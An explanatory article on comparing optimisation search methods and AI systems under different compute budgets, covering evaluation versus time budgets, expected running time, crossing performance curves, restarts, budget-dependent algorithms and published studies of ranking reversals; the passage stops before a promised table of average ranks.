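# Comparing Search Methods and AI Systems Under Different Compute Budgets

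## What does it mean to give two search methods the same budget?

A search method looks for good solutions to a problem by proposing candidates and scoring them. Engineers use search methods for problems with too many possible answers to check one by one, such as timetables, circuit layouts and delivery routes. To find out which of two methods is better, researchers run both on the same problem with the same budget, a limit that can be set in scorings or in seconds. The choice of unit can change which method wins, since the one that is ahead after 1,000 scorings may be behind after one second. The same difficulty arises in comparing AI systems, because a language model's score on a test depends partly on how long it is allowed to work.

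### A delivery route as a search problem

A van has to leave a depot, visit 99 addresses and return by the shortest route. The addresses can come in more than 10^155 different orders, too many for any computer to list, so a search method tries only a tiny share of them. Each order it tries is a candidate solution, and calculating the length of that route is an evaluation. Many papers write "function evaluation" because they call the rule that turns a candidate into a score the objective function. This task is known as the travelling salesperson problem, and Weise (2017) uses it in *Measuring the Runtime of (Optimization) Algorithms* to show how differently methods can approach the same task.

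A simple method keeps one route, swaps two addresses at random, and keeps the new route if it is shorter. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of routes, combines and alters them to make new ones, and drops the worst. An ant colony method builds every route from scratch. At each stop, a simulated ant looks at all the unvisited addresses and picks one, guided by the distance and by markings that earlier ants left on promising connections.

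Each of these methods repeats a loop, and one pass through the loop is called an iteration, or a generation in an evolutionary algorithm. Apart from evaluations, a method also spends time on its own calculations, such as sorting the population, updating the ants' markings, or deciding what to try next. This time is called overhead.

Most such methods rely on chance, and a run can get stuck on a mediocre route that no single swap improves. A common remedy is to restart, beginning a new, independent run of the same method that counts against the same budget. A budget of 10,000 evaluations allows one run of 10,000 or ten runs of 1,000, and either way the result is the best route found in any run.

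That route is the best-so-far solution. Li, Branke and Doan (2026), in *Cost-aware Stopping and Benchmarking for Evolutionary Optimization*, define its value after iteration t as

B(t) = the smallest f(x) among all candidates x in iterations 0 to t,

where f(x) is the score of candidate x, here the length of the route. The current population may get worse from one iteration to the next, but B(t) can only fall or stay level.

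### The units of a budget

Iterations are the easiest unit to count. *Metaheuristic optimization of power and energy systems* (2020) notes that many published algorithms stop only when they reach a maximum number of iterations. But an iteration limit is a poor way to give two methods the same budget, because iterations have no standard size. Li and colleagues calculate the compute used in an iteration by multiplying the compute for one evaluation by the number of evaluations, which varies widely between methods.

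Two search methods limited to the same number of iterations can use very different numbers of evaluations. In *Performance Comparison of Single-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms Implemented in Different Frameworks*, Ravber, Šmid and colleagues (2025) used a population of 100 for their genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary algorithm, and 30 for their particle swarm, which moves a group of candidates towards the best places found so far. If each candidate is evaluated once per iteration, the study's limit of 15,000 evaluations allows 150 iterations of the genetic algorithm and 500 of the swarm. A limit of 150 iterations for both would have given the swarm only 4,500 evaluations, compared with 15,000 for the genetic algorithm. Ravber and colleagues advise against iteration limits for this reason. However, five of the 13 software packages they tested had no built-in way to limit evaluations,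 so the team had to add its own counter.

The number of evaluations per iteration depends on how often a method scores each candidate, as well as on population size. In *Fuzzy Adaptive Teaching Learning-based Optimization Strategy*, Zamli, Din and colleagues (2019) compared an existing method with their own variant of it on finding small sets of software tests that still cover the required combinations of settings. In each iteration, the original method moves every candidate twice, once towards the best candidate and once relative to another chosen at random, and scores the result each time. The variant picks one of the two moves and scores once. With equal iterations, the original would have made twice as many evaluations, so the team gave it 50 iterations and the variant 100.

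An iteration limit sometimes does no harm. *The MOEADr Package* (2018), which documents software for problems with several goals, recommends this limit for minor variations of a single algorithm, as long as their iterations take about the same amount of computation. For very different algorithms, it recommends the same number of evaluations, if evaluations take up most of the computation. Even then, the totals may differ slightly, because the program checks the limit only once per iteration and can exceed it.

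The same number of evaluations can take different amounts of time. For the van with its 100 places (the depot included), scoring a new route means looking up 100 distances. After a swap, only the connections around the two swapped addresses change, so the method can update the route's length by subtracting four distances and adding four. An ant building a route makes 99 + 98 + … + 2 = 4,949 comparisons. Each of these counts as one evaluation, though the ant's takes hundreds of times as many elementary steps as the swap. An evaluation count also leaves out overhead. Weise points out that an evolutionary algorithm has the same count whether it sorts its population with a fast procedure or a very slow one.

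Zamli and colleagues timed both methods over 30 runs each, on the same computer, in the same programming language and with matched numbers of evaluations. On one problem, every run of both methods ended with a set of 125 tests, but the original took 69 seconds on average and the variant took 131. The variant has to run an extra fuzzy-logic calculation before each move, and it was slower on five of the six problems in this part of the study. On the sixth it was faster, taking 28 seconds against the original's 41. This may be partly because it chose the local move, the one relative to a random peer, about 80% of the time on that problem, more than on any other. The evaluation counts alone were therefore not enough to predict even which method would be faster.

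"Time" can mean wall-clock time or processor time. Wall-clock time is the time that passes between start and finish, including any waiting while other programs use the machine. Processor time is the time the processor spends on the program. A program that keeps eight processor cores busy for one minute uses one minute of wall-clock time and eight minutes of processor time. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, *Comparing Optimization Algorithms* (Weise, 2025) first introduces "CPU time" as the difference between two readings of the system clock, which is elapsed time, and only later turns to the time the processor consumed. Measuring time captures the hidden work that evaluation counts miss, as Weise notes, but the results depend on the machine, the programming language and whatever else is running. Researchers disagree about which unit to prefer.

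### Three comparisons from one curve

A performance curve plots the best value found so far against the budget spent. For route lengths, the curve falls, usually fast at first and then in small, irregular steps. In one run that Li and colleagues show, the value drops quickly in the early iterations, then hardly changes, then improves sharply around iteration 26.

Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, the description of a widely used benchmarking platform, explain that there are essentially two ways to read a measurement off such a curve. A vertical line fixes the budget, and one reads off the quality. A horizontal line fixes the quality, and one reads off the cost. Since the horizontal axis can carry evaluations or time, this gives three kinds of comparison:

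- In a fixed-evaluation comparison each method gets the same number of evaluations, and the better final solution wins.
- In a fixed-time comparison each method gets the same running time, and again the better final solution wins.
- In a fixed-target comparison the researcher sets a solution quality, and the method that reaches it at the lower cost wins.

They can give different results. Suppose, for example, that the swap method takes 1 millisecond per evaluation, including overhead, and the ant method takes 5 milliseconds.

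| Comparison | Swap method | Ant method | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route after 1,000 evaluations | 620 km | 590 km | Ant |
| Best route after 1 second | 620 km | 660 km | Swap |
| Evaluations to reach 600 km | 3,000 | 900 | Ant |
| Time to reach 600 km | 3 s | 4.5 s | Swap |

The two methods are the same in every row. The ant method makes better use of each evaluation but can complete only 200 per second. Moving the lines can also change which method wins where the two curves cross.

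A researcher can usually get all of these readings from the same runs if the log is detailed enough. One optimisation program on PyPI, the public index of Python software, has separate settings for the maximum number of evaluations, the maximum number of milliseconds, and a goal value at which to stop. Its documentation warns that a run with only a goal may never end. IOHprofiler's *Iterative Optimization Heuristics Profiler*, an online analysis tool, uses one set of recorded runs to show either the evaluations needed to reach a chosen target or the quality reached at a chosen budget. SciML's *Black-Box Global Optimizer Benchmarks* record the wall-clock time of the first evaluation that meets the target, and use those times to calculate how often each method succeeds within a given time.

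Hansen and colleagues argue that a fixed target is the better choice because it supports statements such as "ten times faster", which mean the same on every problem. A fixed budget leads to statements such as "half the remaining error", and nobody can tell in general how much harder it is to halve an error. If the budget is generous, one method can also win by a negligible margin after both have solved the problem for all practical purposes. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, a survey of good practice, agree that fixed-target results are easier to interpret, but they also see an advantage in fixed budgets. Every real computation has a limited budget, so a fixed-budget result always exists, whereas some runs never reach the target. The objection about meaning is also weaker when the score is in a useful unit such as kilometres driven, because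 a dispatcher knows what 30 km less driving is worth.

A dispatcher could also let the budget vary between methods. Li and colleagues score a search by adding its total cost to the best value it has found so far, with both on the same scale. Their rule stops a run once the improvement predicted for the next iteration has stayed below that iteration's cost several times in a row. Each method then runs for as long as is worthwhile for it. But someone has to decide how many kilometres a second of computing is worth, and a different rate may favour a different method.

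### Expected running time

Fixed-target comparisons need a way to deal with runs that fail. Leaving them out flatters a method that succeeds rarely but quickly. The usual solution in continuous optimisation, where candidates are lists of numbers, is the expected running time:

expected running time = total cost of all runs, failed ones included ÷ number of successful runs.

The compute used can be measured in evaluations or in time. Suppose the swap method has five runs, each with a target of 600 km and a limit of 10,000 evaluations. Three runs reach the target, after 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 evaluations, and the other two use all 10,000 without reaching it. The five runs use 29,000 evaluations in total, or about 9,667 per successful run. The average over the successful runs alone is 3,000.

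The formula estimates how many evaluations a user needs if they restart the method until it succeeds. If p is the chance that a run succeeds, the user will have (1 − p)/p failed runs on average before the first success. Here p is 3/5, so the average is two thirds of a failed run, or 6,667 evaluations. The successful run adds 3,000, for a total of 9,667. A method that reaches the target in every run after 8,000 evaluations would need fewer evaluations on average, although its successful runs are longer.

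But the figure depends on when the method stops a failed run. If the swap method had stopped each run at 5,000 evaluations, its three successes would have been the same and its two failures would have used half as many evaluations. The total would be 19,000 and the expected running time 6,333, which beats the steadier method. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but leave open whether it is a flaw, because the stopping rule can be treated either as a trivial detail of the program or as a part of the method that deserves to be measured.

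If no run succeeds, the expected running time is undefined. With few successes it is unreliable, and Hansen and colleagues point out that even 4 successes in 15 runs against 0 in 15 is not a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues report that for route problems, researchers more often use a penalised average over all runs, which counts each failed run as a multiple of the limit, commonly ten times. For the five runs with the limit of 10,000, that gives 41,800 evaluations. The penalty is a convention, and it counts a failed run as far more evaluations than trying again would take.

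### Budgets for AI systems

A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Its inference budget is the computation it may use on a task after training. Testers can limit the number of tokens the model writes, including its written reasoning before the answer. They can also limit the number of attempts, often counting a task as solved if any attempt is correct. With an agent, a model that works over many steps and can use tools, they can limit tool calls, which are requests to run a program, search the web or open a file. They can also limit the money or wall-clock time spent. The harness is the program around the model that passes it tool results and enforces these limits.

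Tokens, money and tool calls are no easier to convert into one another than iterations, evaluations and seconds are. Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one. Prices differ between providers. One tool call may read a short file, while another may start an hour-long experiment.

An agent that repairs a faulty program resembles a search method. Each change it writes is a candidate, each test run is an evaluation whose failures guide the next change, and starting over is a restart. The resemblance is weaker on many other tasks, because the model gets no score while it works. It may reach the right answer to a mathematics question, then change it and submit a wrong one. More budget can therefore make the result worse, which cannot happen when a search method reports the best value it has found so far.

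The larger difference is in what happens before the budget starts. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues recommend that all search methods in a comparison begin from the same starting points, so that a lucky start does not decide the result. Two language models cannot begin from the same point, because they were trained differently. One may have learned so much about a type of problem that it writes down the answer within a hundred tokens, while another needs ten thousand to work it out or never finds it. An equal inference budget does not remove this difference, so the scores reflect the training as well as the search. Search methods have a milder form of the same problem, because researchers tune a method's settings beforehand, and settings that suit one budget may do badly at a very different one. But tuning adjusts a handful of settings, or at most a few dozen, while training supplies nearly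 everything a model knows about the problem.

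## Why can a ranking reverse when the budget changes?

Two search methods can change places for two separate reasons. Their performance curves may cross, so that one method is ahead at small budgets and the other at large ones. Or the researcher may switch from counting evaluations to measuring time, which stretches the curve of a slow method more than the curve of a fast one. An invented example with two methods, A and B, shows both effects. The error of a method is the gap between the best value it has found and the best value possible. After n evaluations, it is

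- 10/n^(1/2) for A
- 40/n^(3/4) for B.

### Curves that cross

A is better at first. After 100 evaluations its error is 1.00 and B's is 1.26. But B improves faster: to halve its error it needs about 2.5 times as many evaluations, while A needs four times as many. The curves cross where

10/n^(1/2) = 40/n^(3/4).

Multiplying both sides by n^(3/4) and dividing by 10 gives n^(1/4) = 4, so n = 4^4 = 256. At that point, both errors are 0.625. B has the lower error for any larger n, and after 10,000 evaluations its error is 0.04, compared with 0.10 for A.

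Real curves are less smooth, but they also cross. *REMBGO for Evaluation-Limited Optimization* (2026) compared five methods, and the one that ranked first after 125 evaluations ranked last after a million.

A common reason is population size. A small population improves quickly by concentrating on the best region it has found, but that region may be the wrong one. A large population uses many evaluations exploring other regions before it settles on one. *Tuning Differential Evolution for Cheap, Medium, and Expensive Computational Budgets* (Tanabe and Fukunaga, 2015) studied differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm for problems whose solutions are lists of numbers. A program chose the algorithm's settings separately for three budgets. For solutions with 20 numbers, the chosen population sizes work out to 6 for a budget of 2,000 evaluations, 23 for 200,000 and 29 for 2 million. On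 24 other problems, the settings tuned for the smallest budget did poorly at the two larger ones. At the smallest budget, however, the settings tuned for the middle budget did slightly better than the ones tuned for that budget.

Choosing when to stop a run is therefore part of choosing a method. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026) argues that a designer who stops early to look at the designs so far is in effect using a different optimiser from one who lets the run finish.

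### From evaluations to seconds

Suppose A takes 1 millisecond per evaluation, including overhead, and B takes 10. In 10 seconds, A completes 10,000 evaluations and reaches an error of 0.10, while B completes 1,000 and reaches 0.22. A therefore has the lower error when each method gets 10 seconds, even though B has the lower error when each gets 10,000 evaluations.

To find where the curves cross in time, let r be B's cost per evaluation divided by A's. While A completes m evaluations, B completes m/r. The errors are equal when

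10/m^(1/2) = 40/(m/r)^(3/4) = 40 × r^(3/4)/m^(3/4).

This simplifies to m^(1/4) = 4 × r^(3/4), and therefore

m = 256 × r^3.

Here r is 10, so B overtakes A when A has made 256,000 evaluations, which takes 256 seconds. By then B has made 25,600, and both errors are about 0.02. (That the crossing is at 256 in both units is an accident of the numbers, because r^3 milliseconds happens to be one second.)

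B is ten times slower per evaluation, yet this multiplies the number of evaluations A can make before B catches up by a thousand. The power of r depends on how fast the two methods improve. If the errors are a/n^α and b/n^β, with β larger than α, the crossing is at

m = (b/a)^(1/(β − α)) × r^(β/(β − α)).

With exponents of 1/2 and 3/4, the power is 3. If B's exponent were 0.6, the power would be 6, and a 10% difference in speed would move the crossing by 77%. Small differences in speed can therefore move the crossing a lot when two methods improve at similar rates.

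They matter much less when the evaluation itself is slow. If an evaluation takes c milliseconds for either method, then

r = (c + overhead of B)/(c + overhead of A).

As c grows, both overheads become negligible relative to c, and r approaches 1. The table assumes that A has almost no overhead and B has 9 milliseconds of overhead per evaluation.

| Time for one evaluation | r | Crossing, in evaluations of A |
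|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 10 | 256,000 |
| 10 ms | 1.9 | 1,756 |
| 100 ms | 1.09 | 332 |
| 1 s | 1.009 | 263 |

One can give both methods n evaluations, or give both the time A needs for n evaluations. The two comparisons have different winners whenever n lies between 256 and the figure in the last column. That range includes most budgets anyone would try in the first row and almost none in the last. Tanabe and Fukunaga mention simulations that take up to ten minutes to score one candidate, and for those, the choice of unit would make no practical difference. Tušar, Hansen and Brockhoff (2017) explain in *Anytime Benchmarking of Budget-Dependent Algorithms with the COCO Platform* that evaluations in real applications often take longer than a method's own calculations, which is the usual argument for counting evaluations.

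The argument holds only if an evaluation takes the same time in both methods and overhead stays small throughout the run. The swap method and the ant method did not meet the first condition on the delivery route. *Is Selection All You Need in Differential Evolution?* (2025) presents a method that may not meet the second. It never discards a candidate, so choosing which candidates to build on takes longer as the run continues. The paper describes this as acceptable because evaluations take up most of the run time in most practical applications. But with fast evaluations, r would rise during the run, and a single figure for time per evaluation would understate how slow the method becomes.

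A faster machine can also reverse a result, because the same time limit then allows more evaluations. In 200 seconds, A makes 200,000 evaluations and B makes 20,000, and A wins narrowly with 0.0224 against B's 0.0238. On a machine that runs both methods twice as fast, A makes 400,000 evaluations and B makes 40,000 in the same time, and B wins with 0.0141 against A's 0.0158. The value of r is still 10 and the crossing is still at 256,000 evaluations of A, but A now reaches it after 128 seconds instead of 256, which is within the limit.

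### When the ranking cannot reverse

Neither effect can reverse a ranking if one method is at least as good as the other at every number of evaluations and at every running time.

The second condition follows from the first if the better method is also at least as fast per evaluation, because it then completes at least as many evaluations within any time limit, and extra evaluations can never make a best-so-far value worse. If the better method is slower, taking r times as long per evaluation, the second condition holds only if its rival needs at least r times as many evaluations to reach any given quality.

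A third method, C, has an error of 2/n^(1/2), which is a fifth of A's at every number of evaluations. A needs 25 times as many evaluations as C to reach the same error, because error falls with the square root of the number of evaluations. C therefore beats A at every time limit if each of its evaluations takes less than 25 times as long as one of A's. If each takes 30 times as long, A wins at every time limit. Measuring the budget in time instead of evaluations then reverses the ranking, even though the curves never cross in either unit.

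*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition to compare methods when the budget is unknown. At each point in time, it estimates how likely each method is to come first on a randomly chosen problem. If one method has a higher probability than another at every point, it has "anytime dominance" over the other, and a user can drop the dominated method whatever the deadline. The methods that no other method dominates form a shortlist, which would include both A and B because each leads at some budgets.

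Wurth and colleagues object to the common practice of summarizing a whole curve by the area under or over it. A method that improves quickly and then stalls can have the same area as one that starts slowly and keeps improving, so the area doesn't show that their curves cross.

Stable rankings do occur in practice. In *Robust Differential Evolution via Nonlinear Population Size Reduction and Adaptive Restart* (2025), the order of the methods hardly changed with the evaluation budget on two of three sets of test problems. But a test shows the ranking only at the budgets tested. A researcher who ran A and B for up to 200 evaluations would find A ahead at every budget and might conclude that it dominates.

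### Random variation and restarts

The formulas for A and B leave out variation between runs, which can hide which method is better near a crossing. At 200 seconds, the errors of 0.0224 and 0.0238 are about 6% apart. If these are averages and single runs have a standard deviation of 20% around them, a researcher who runs each method five times will see the worse method ahead in about three out of ten comparisons. An experiment can therefore locate a crossing only within a range of budgets, which narrows with more runs.

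One way to show the variation is to replace the single curve with probabilities. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (2024) works with the probability that a method reaches a given quality within a given number of evaluations.

When runs vary, the winner can also depend on how the researcher summarises them. Suppose one in ten runs of B gets stuck early at an error of 1.0, while the other nine follow the formula and A never gets stuck. After 10,000 evaluations, B beats A in nine runs out of ten, but B's average error is 0.136, which is worse than A's 0.10. Wurth and colleagues would count the wins, though they accept that the size of a difference can add information when the score is in a meaningful unit. For example, a dispatcher who pays for every kilometre might well prefer A because its average error is lower.

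Restarts change the result again, because B can split its 10,000 evaluations among several shorter runs.

| How B spends 10,000 evaluations | Error if at least one run does not get stuck | Chance that all runs get stuck | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 10,000 | 0.040 | 10% | 0.136 |
| 2 runs of 5,000 | 0.067 | 1% | 0.077 |
| 5 runs of 2,000 | 0.134 | 0.001% | 0.134 |

With two runs, B's usual result gets worse but its average drops below A's 0.10, so B wins on both measures. With five runs, each run is too short and B loses on both. Restarting helps only if the protection against a bad run outweighs the progress a longer run would have made. A's runs never get stuck in this example, so restarting A would only waste evaluations.

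A program has to decide during the run whether the search has stalled. Tanabe and Fukunaga restart one of their methods when the candidates or their scores have become nearly identical, or when the best value has not improved for 500 evaluations per number in the solution. They warn that restarting too readily abandons searches that are still making progress, while restarting too late wastes time on stalled ones. Some methods also change with each restart. One that Tanabe and Fukunaga use for comparison doubles its population every time, so a larger budget allows a broader search as well as a longer one.

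The expected running time is only the average time it takes to get a success by restarting. To estimate the whole distribution, Hansen and colleagues draw recorded runs at random until they draw a successful one, add up the running times, and repeat this hundreds of times. The totals can be much longer than any real run. Hansen and colleagues argue that restarts generally don't change the assessment of a method in this kind of fixed-target comparison. Restarts produce more successes, but at longer running times, so they add to the right-hand end of the curve without changing the earlier part.

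### Methods that take the budget as an input

That reasoning assumes that the first part of a long run looks like a short run. For some methods it does not. L-SHADE, a version of differential evolution, starts with a large population and shrinks it steadily until the budget runs out. Tanabe and Fukunaga, who developed it, set the size of the next population to

N = N_start − (N_start − 4) × evaluations used/maximum evaluations,

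rounded to a whole number. Four is the smallest population with which its rule for making new candidates works. A usual starting size for solutions with 10 numbers is 180.

| Evaluations used | Population if the maximum is 1,000 | Population if the maximum is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 180 |
| 500 | 92 | 179 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 178 |

After 1,000 evaluations, an L-SHADE run with a budget of 1,000 has narrowed its search to four candidates, while a run with a budget of 100,000 has hardly begun to narrow. Tanabe and Fukunaga observed that L-SHADE's candidates tend not to converge on one place until the method has used its whole budget. Researchers therefore cannot read L-SHADE's result for a budget of 1,000 from the curve of a 100,000-evaluation run, although they could with most methods.

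Herzog, Brest and Bošković (2023) point out in *How to Set the Maximum Number of Function Evaluations* that this maximum both ends an L-SHADE run and influences its population size. Under a time limit, the run may end before reaching the maximum, but the maximum still influences the population size, so someone has to guess in advance how many evaluations will fit. If they enter 100,000 and time runs out after 20,000, the population is still 145 when the run stops, and the poor result is due as much to the guess as to the method.

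*Is Selection All You Need in Differential Evolution?* compared L-SHADE, which shrinks its population during the run, with SHADE, the same method without the shrinking, on 30 problems. SHADE tended to do best for roughly the first tenth of the budget, and L-SHADE had overtaken it by the midpoint. L-SHADE could still be the better choice for someone with only a tenth of the budget, because that person would set the maximum to the smaller budget, and L-SHADE would then shrink its population ten times as fast.

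L-SHADE is one of several kinds of budget-dependent method. Tušar and colleagues describe hybrid methods that reserve some evaluations to refine the best solutions at the end. Others build a fast approximate model of the problem and save some of the real evaluations until just before the budget runs out. In their own experiment, Tušar and colleagues set the population size of differential evolution according to the total budget. For solutions with 10 numbers, the population had 12 candidates for a budget of 100 evaluations and 48 for a budget of 10,000. Versions with smaller budgets generally improved faster at the start, although the two with the smallest budgets performed almost the same over the first 100 evaluations.

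Tušar and colleagues draw a fair curve for a budget-dependent method by running it from scratch at a series of increasing budgets and joining the results. With budgets of 100 and 1,000 evaluations, for example, the first 100 points come from the first run, and points 101 to 1,000 come from the second. Doing this for every budget up to 100,000 would take about 5 billion evaluations. Using ten budgets for each tenfold increase, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, reduces the total to fewer than 490,000. Wurth and colleagues compare each budget setting of such a method as a separate method.

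A method can do well without rules that depend on the budget. The method that never discards a candidate changes how strongly it favours the better candidates according to what has worked so far, and its rules include no maximum budget. On the 30 problems with 10 numbers per solution, it finished significantly better than L-SHADE on 10 and worse on 6. With 50 numbers per solution, it was better on 9 and worse on 11.

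### Interruptible and contract algorithms

*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) distinguishes interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms. A user can stop an interruptible algorithm at any moment and get a reasonable answer. A contract algorithm takes its running time as an input and guarantees a proper result only if it gets all of that time. If the user stops it sooner, the result may be meaningless (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*).

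L-SHADE falls between the two. It can always return its best solution so far if stopped early, but the quality of that solution depends on completing the planned run, much as with a contract algorithm. An AI agent that is told its time limit may be similar if it plans its work around that limit.

According to Zilberstein et al., in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, many AI techniques provide useful contract algorithms that are not interruptible. Russell and Zilberstein proposed making such an algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer and longer contracts. If the contracts last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, they finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. A user who interrupts just before 15 seconds gets the result of the 4-second contract, having waited nearly four times as long. As the contracts grow, this worst-case ratio approaches 4, and Angelopoulos and colleagues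 note that no other schedule can guarantee a lower one.

The factor of four is enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose that A is interruptible and that B follows its formula only when the user sets its budget in advance. If the user announces a limit of 10,000 evaluations, B wins with an error of 0.04 against A's 0.10. If the limit is not known in advance, B has to use the doubling schedule, and its longest finished run may be only just over 2,500 evaluations. B's error is then about 0.11, so A wins with 0.10.

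A forecast of the deadline can help B. If the forecast is exactly right, the schedule can be shifted so that one contract ends at the deadline. That contract takes up half of the total, which in the example means 5,000 evaluations and an error of 0.067, so B wins again. But Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the interruption comes just before the forecast time, the long contract is unfinished and the ratio goes back to nearly 4. They also show that when a forecast assigns probabilities to different deadlines, a schedule can reduce the ratio of the expected deadline to the expected length of the longest finished contract to about 2.77, while keeping the worst-case ratio from exceeding 4.

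## How often do optimisation rankings reverse as evaluations increase?

Methods A and B change places because of their formulas, but many real methods do too, at least when the budgets are far enough apart. In *Swarm Intelligence and Evolutionary Algorithms* (2017), Adam Piotrowski's team compared 33 methods on 22 real-world problems, with budgets from 5,000 to 500,000 evaluations. The methods that did best at low budgets were among the worst at high ones, and vice versa. Particle swarms tended to do relatively well with few evaluations, and differential evolution and genetic algorithms with many.

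Piotrowski's group followed this up in 2025 with *Metaheuristics should be tested on large benchmark set with various numbers of function evaluations*. (Metaheuristics are general-purpose search methods.) According to *Robust Differential Evolution via Nonlinear Population Size Reduction and Adaptive Restart*, the follow-up also found that methods that excel with small budgets may do much worse with large ones, and that methods suited to large budgets struggle when evaluations are scarce.

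Most comparisons cannot show a reversal because they use a single budget, often one taken from a competition. The IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) holds a competition almost every year and publishes test problems with an evaluation limit. These limits have ranged from 50 evaluations per dimension (each number in a solution is one dimension) to 10 million evaluations in total. A common limit is 10,000 per dimension, or 100,000 evaluations for a problem with 10 dimensions.

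### Seven times the usual budget

Kazikova, Pluhacek and Senkerik (2021), in *How Does the Number of Objective Function Evaluations Impact Our Understanding*, tested whether conclusions about which method is better at 10,000 evaluations per dimension still hold at 70,000. They compared five swarm methods: Particle Swarm Optimization, Cuckoo Search, the Bat Algorithm, the Firefly Algorithm and the Bison Algorithm. They ran each method 51 times on every problem in the 2015 and 2017 competition sets, in 10, 30, 50 and 100 dimensions. They then counted how often each method was significantly better than another.

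The Bison Algorithm had the most wins on both sets at the usual budget, but Cuckoo Search had the most at seven times that budget, with its biggest gains in the lower dimensions. Kazikova herself had introduced the Bison Algorithm in 2018. A paper promoting it could have reported a win at the recommended limit without breaking any competition rules.

Almost every method found better solutions with more evaluations. The ranking changed because some methods gained more than others, not because the Bison Algorithm got worse. The Firefly Algorithm is the clearest example. Its longer runs were significantly better than its shorter ones on a net 93% of the 2015 problems, but its average rank among the five methods worsened.

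The Bat Algorithm was the exception, with slightly worse results at the larger budget. Since a best-so-far value cannot get worse, this probably comes from chance differences between the two sets of runs, or from how the program records its best solution.

Kazikova and colleagues also tested the winners of the 2015 and 2017 competitions on the problems from their own competitions. Each ranked first at both budgets, well ahead of the swarm methods. On several problems, however, the winner's lead was significant at the usual budget but not at the larger one. One likely reason is that a method cannot improve on an exact solution, while its rivals can still catch up. The 2015 winner sometimes found the exact optimum within the usual budget, and in 10 dimensions it gained nothing overall from extra evaluations. In 30 dimensions, the extra evaluations significantly improved its results on 9 of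 the 15 problems.

### Runs that stall and then improve

On one problem with 100 dimensions, the average error of some methods hardly moved for more than 700,000 evaluations. The usual budget is one million, so the search would have looked finished. With a budget of seven million, some of those methods began to improve again. Cuckoo Search recovered like this repeatedly, the Firefly Algorithm, the Bison Algorithm and the particle swarm did so on some problems, and even the competition winners did so in a few cases. Longer runs do not always help, though. On another problem, the curves stayed flat for more than 6.5 million evaluations.

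These are averages over 51 runs, so a renewed drop may come from a few runs that escaped a poor region while the rest stayed stuck. The curves are also coarse, because Kazikova and colleagues drew each one from 14 recorded values, and in the longest runs most of those values are 700,000 evaluations apart.

A late recovery is also not yet a reason to prefer one long run to seven restarts with the same total compute budget. But because methods can recover late, a flat curve is not enough to conclude that a method has reached its limit and that its rank is therefore final.

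### When the problems change along with the budget

In the largest comparison across competitions, *Choice of benchmark optimization problems does matter* (2023), Piotrowski, Napiorkowski and Piotrowska ran 73 methods dating from the 1960s to 2022 on nine competitions based on the problem sets of 2011, 2014, 2017 and 2020. One group of methods did best on the older sets, but almost all the leaders on the 2020 set were mediocre or poor on the older ones, including the real-world problems of 2011.

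This comparison can't show how much of the reversal the larger budget caused, because the two problem sets also differ in other ways. The 2020 competition allows one million evaluations in 10 dimensions, compared with 100,000 in 2017. Its problems are also different, fewer in number, and limited to 20 dimensions, while the 2017 set goes up to 100. Piotrowski and colleagues used each method's published settings, and they warn that tuning the settings separately for each problem set might alter the results.

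*Robust Differential Evolution via Nonlinear Population Size Reduction and Adaptive Restart* helps to separate the effect of the budget from that of the problem set, because it varied the budget within each set. It compared seven methods from the differential evolution family. At the official budgets, NL-SHADE-RSP and j2020 came sixth and last on the 2017 problems, but second and third on the 2020 problems. The budget alone does not seem to explain this difference, because both methods stayed at the bottom of the 2017 ranking at every budget from 500 to 10,000 evaluations per dimension. On the 2020 problems, both improved steadily over the same range.

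More evaluations helped these two methods catch up on one set of problems but not on the other. Problem size probably explains part of the difference. On the 2017 problems, NL-SHADE-RSP came third in 10 dimensions but sixth in each of 30, 50 and 100 dimensions. Both methods might still have risen on the 2017 set with the much larger budgets of the 2020 competition, which were not tested on those problems.

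### 294 implementations at seven budgets

In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024) compared 294 algorithm implementations from several software libraries on the same problems at seven budgets, from 10 to 10,000 evaluations per dimension. The problems were the 24 standard functions of the COCO platform, in 2, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. They ran each implementation 50 times on each function in each dimension, for a total of 1.4 million runs.

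The best-performing method often depended on the budget. For example, on two of the functions in 10 dimensions, one library's version of differential evolution did well at low budgets, but BIPOP-CMA-ES overtook it as the budget grew. BIPOP-CMA-ES uses its successful candidates to adjust its search directions and restarts with populations of different sizes.

The top method among 294 can lead by a small margin, so Vermetten and colleagues also measured how much each method adds to a collection of others. They drew 5,000 random collections of up to 20 methods, took the best result in each collection on every function, and calculated how much adding a given method improved that result. Most of the 30 methods that added most overall added more at low budgets, but BIPOP-CMA-ES, the simpler CMA-ES and several versions of differential evolution added more as the budget increased. Choosing a collection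 from the results at 10,000 evaluations per dimension could therefore leave out many of the methods that are most useful in a short search.

At large budgets, many methods solve the easiest functions to the required precision, so those functions have no single winner. The low-budget results come from the early part of long runs. This understates the low-budget performance of methods whose behaviour depends on the total budget, such as L-SHADE, one of the 294 methods.

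Nominally the same algorithm could also perform very differently in different libraries, so a method's rank may reflect its implementation as well as the budget.

### Reversals between near-equals

A ranking can also change with the budget when there is hardly anything to choose between the methods. Herzog, Brest and Bošković (2023), in *A Comparison of the State-of-the-Art Evolutionary Algorithms with Different Stopping Conditions*, took the top four methods of the 2022 competition and ran each 30 times on its 12 problems, with four different budgets. On each problem the best method gets rank 1 and the worst rank 4. These are the average ranks in 10 dimensions:

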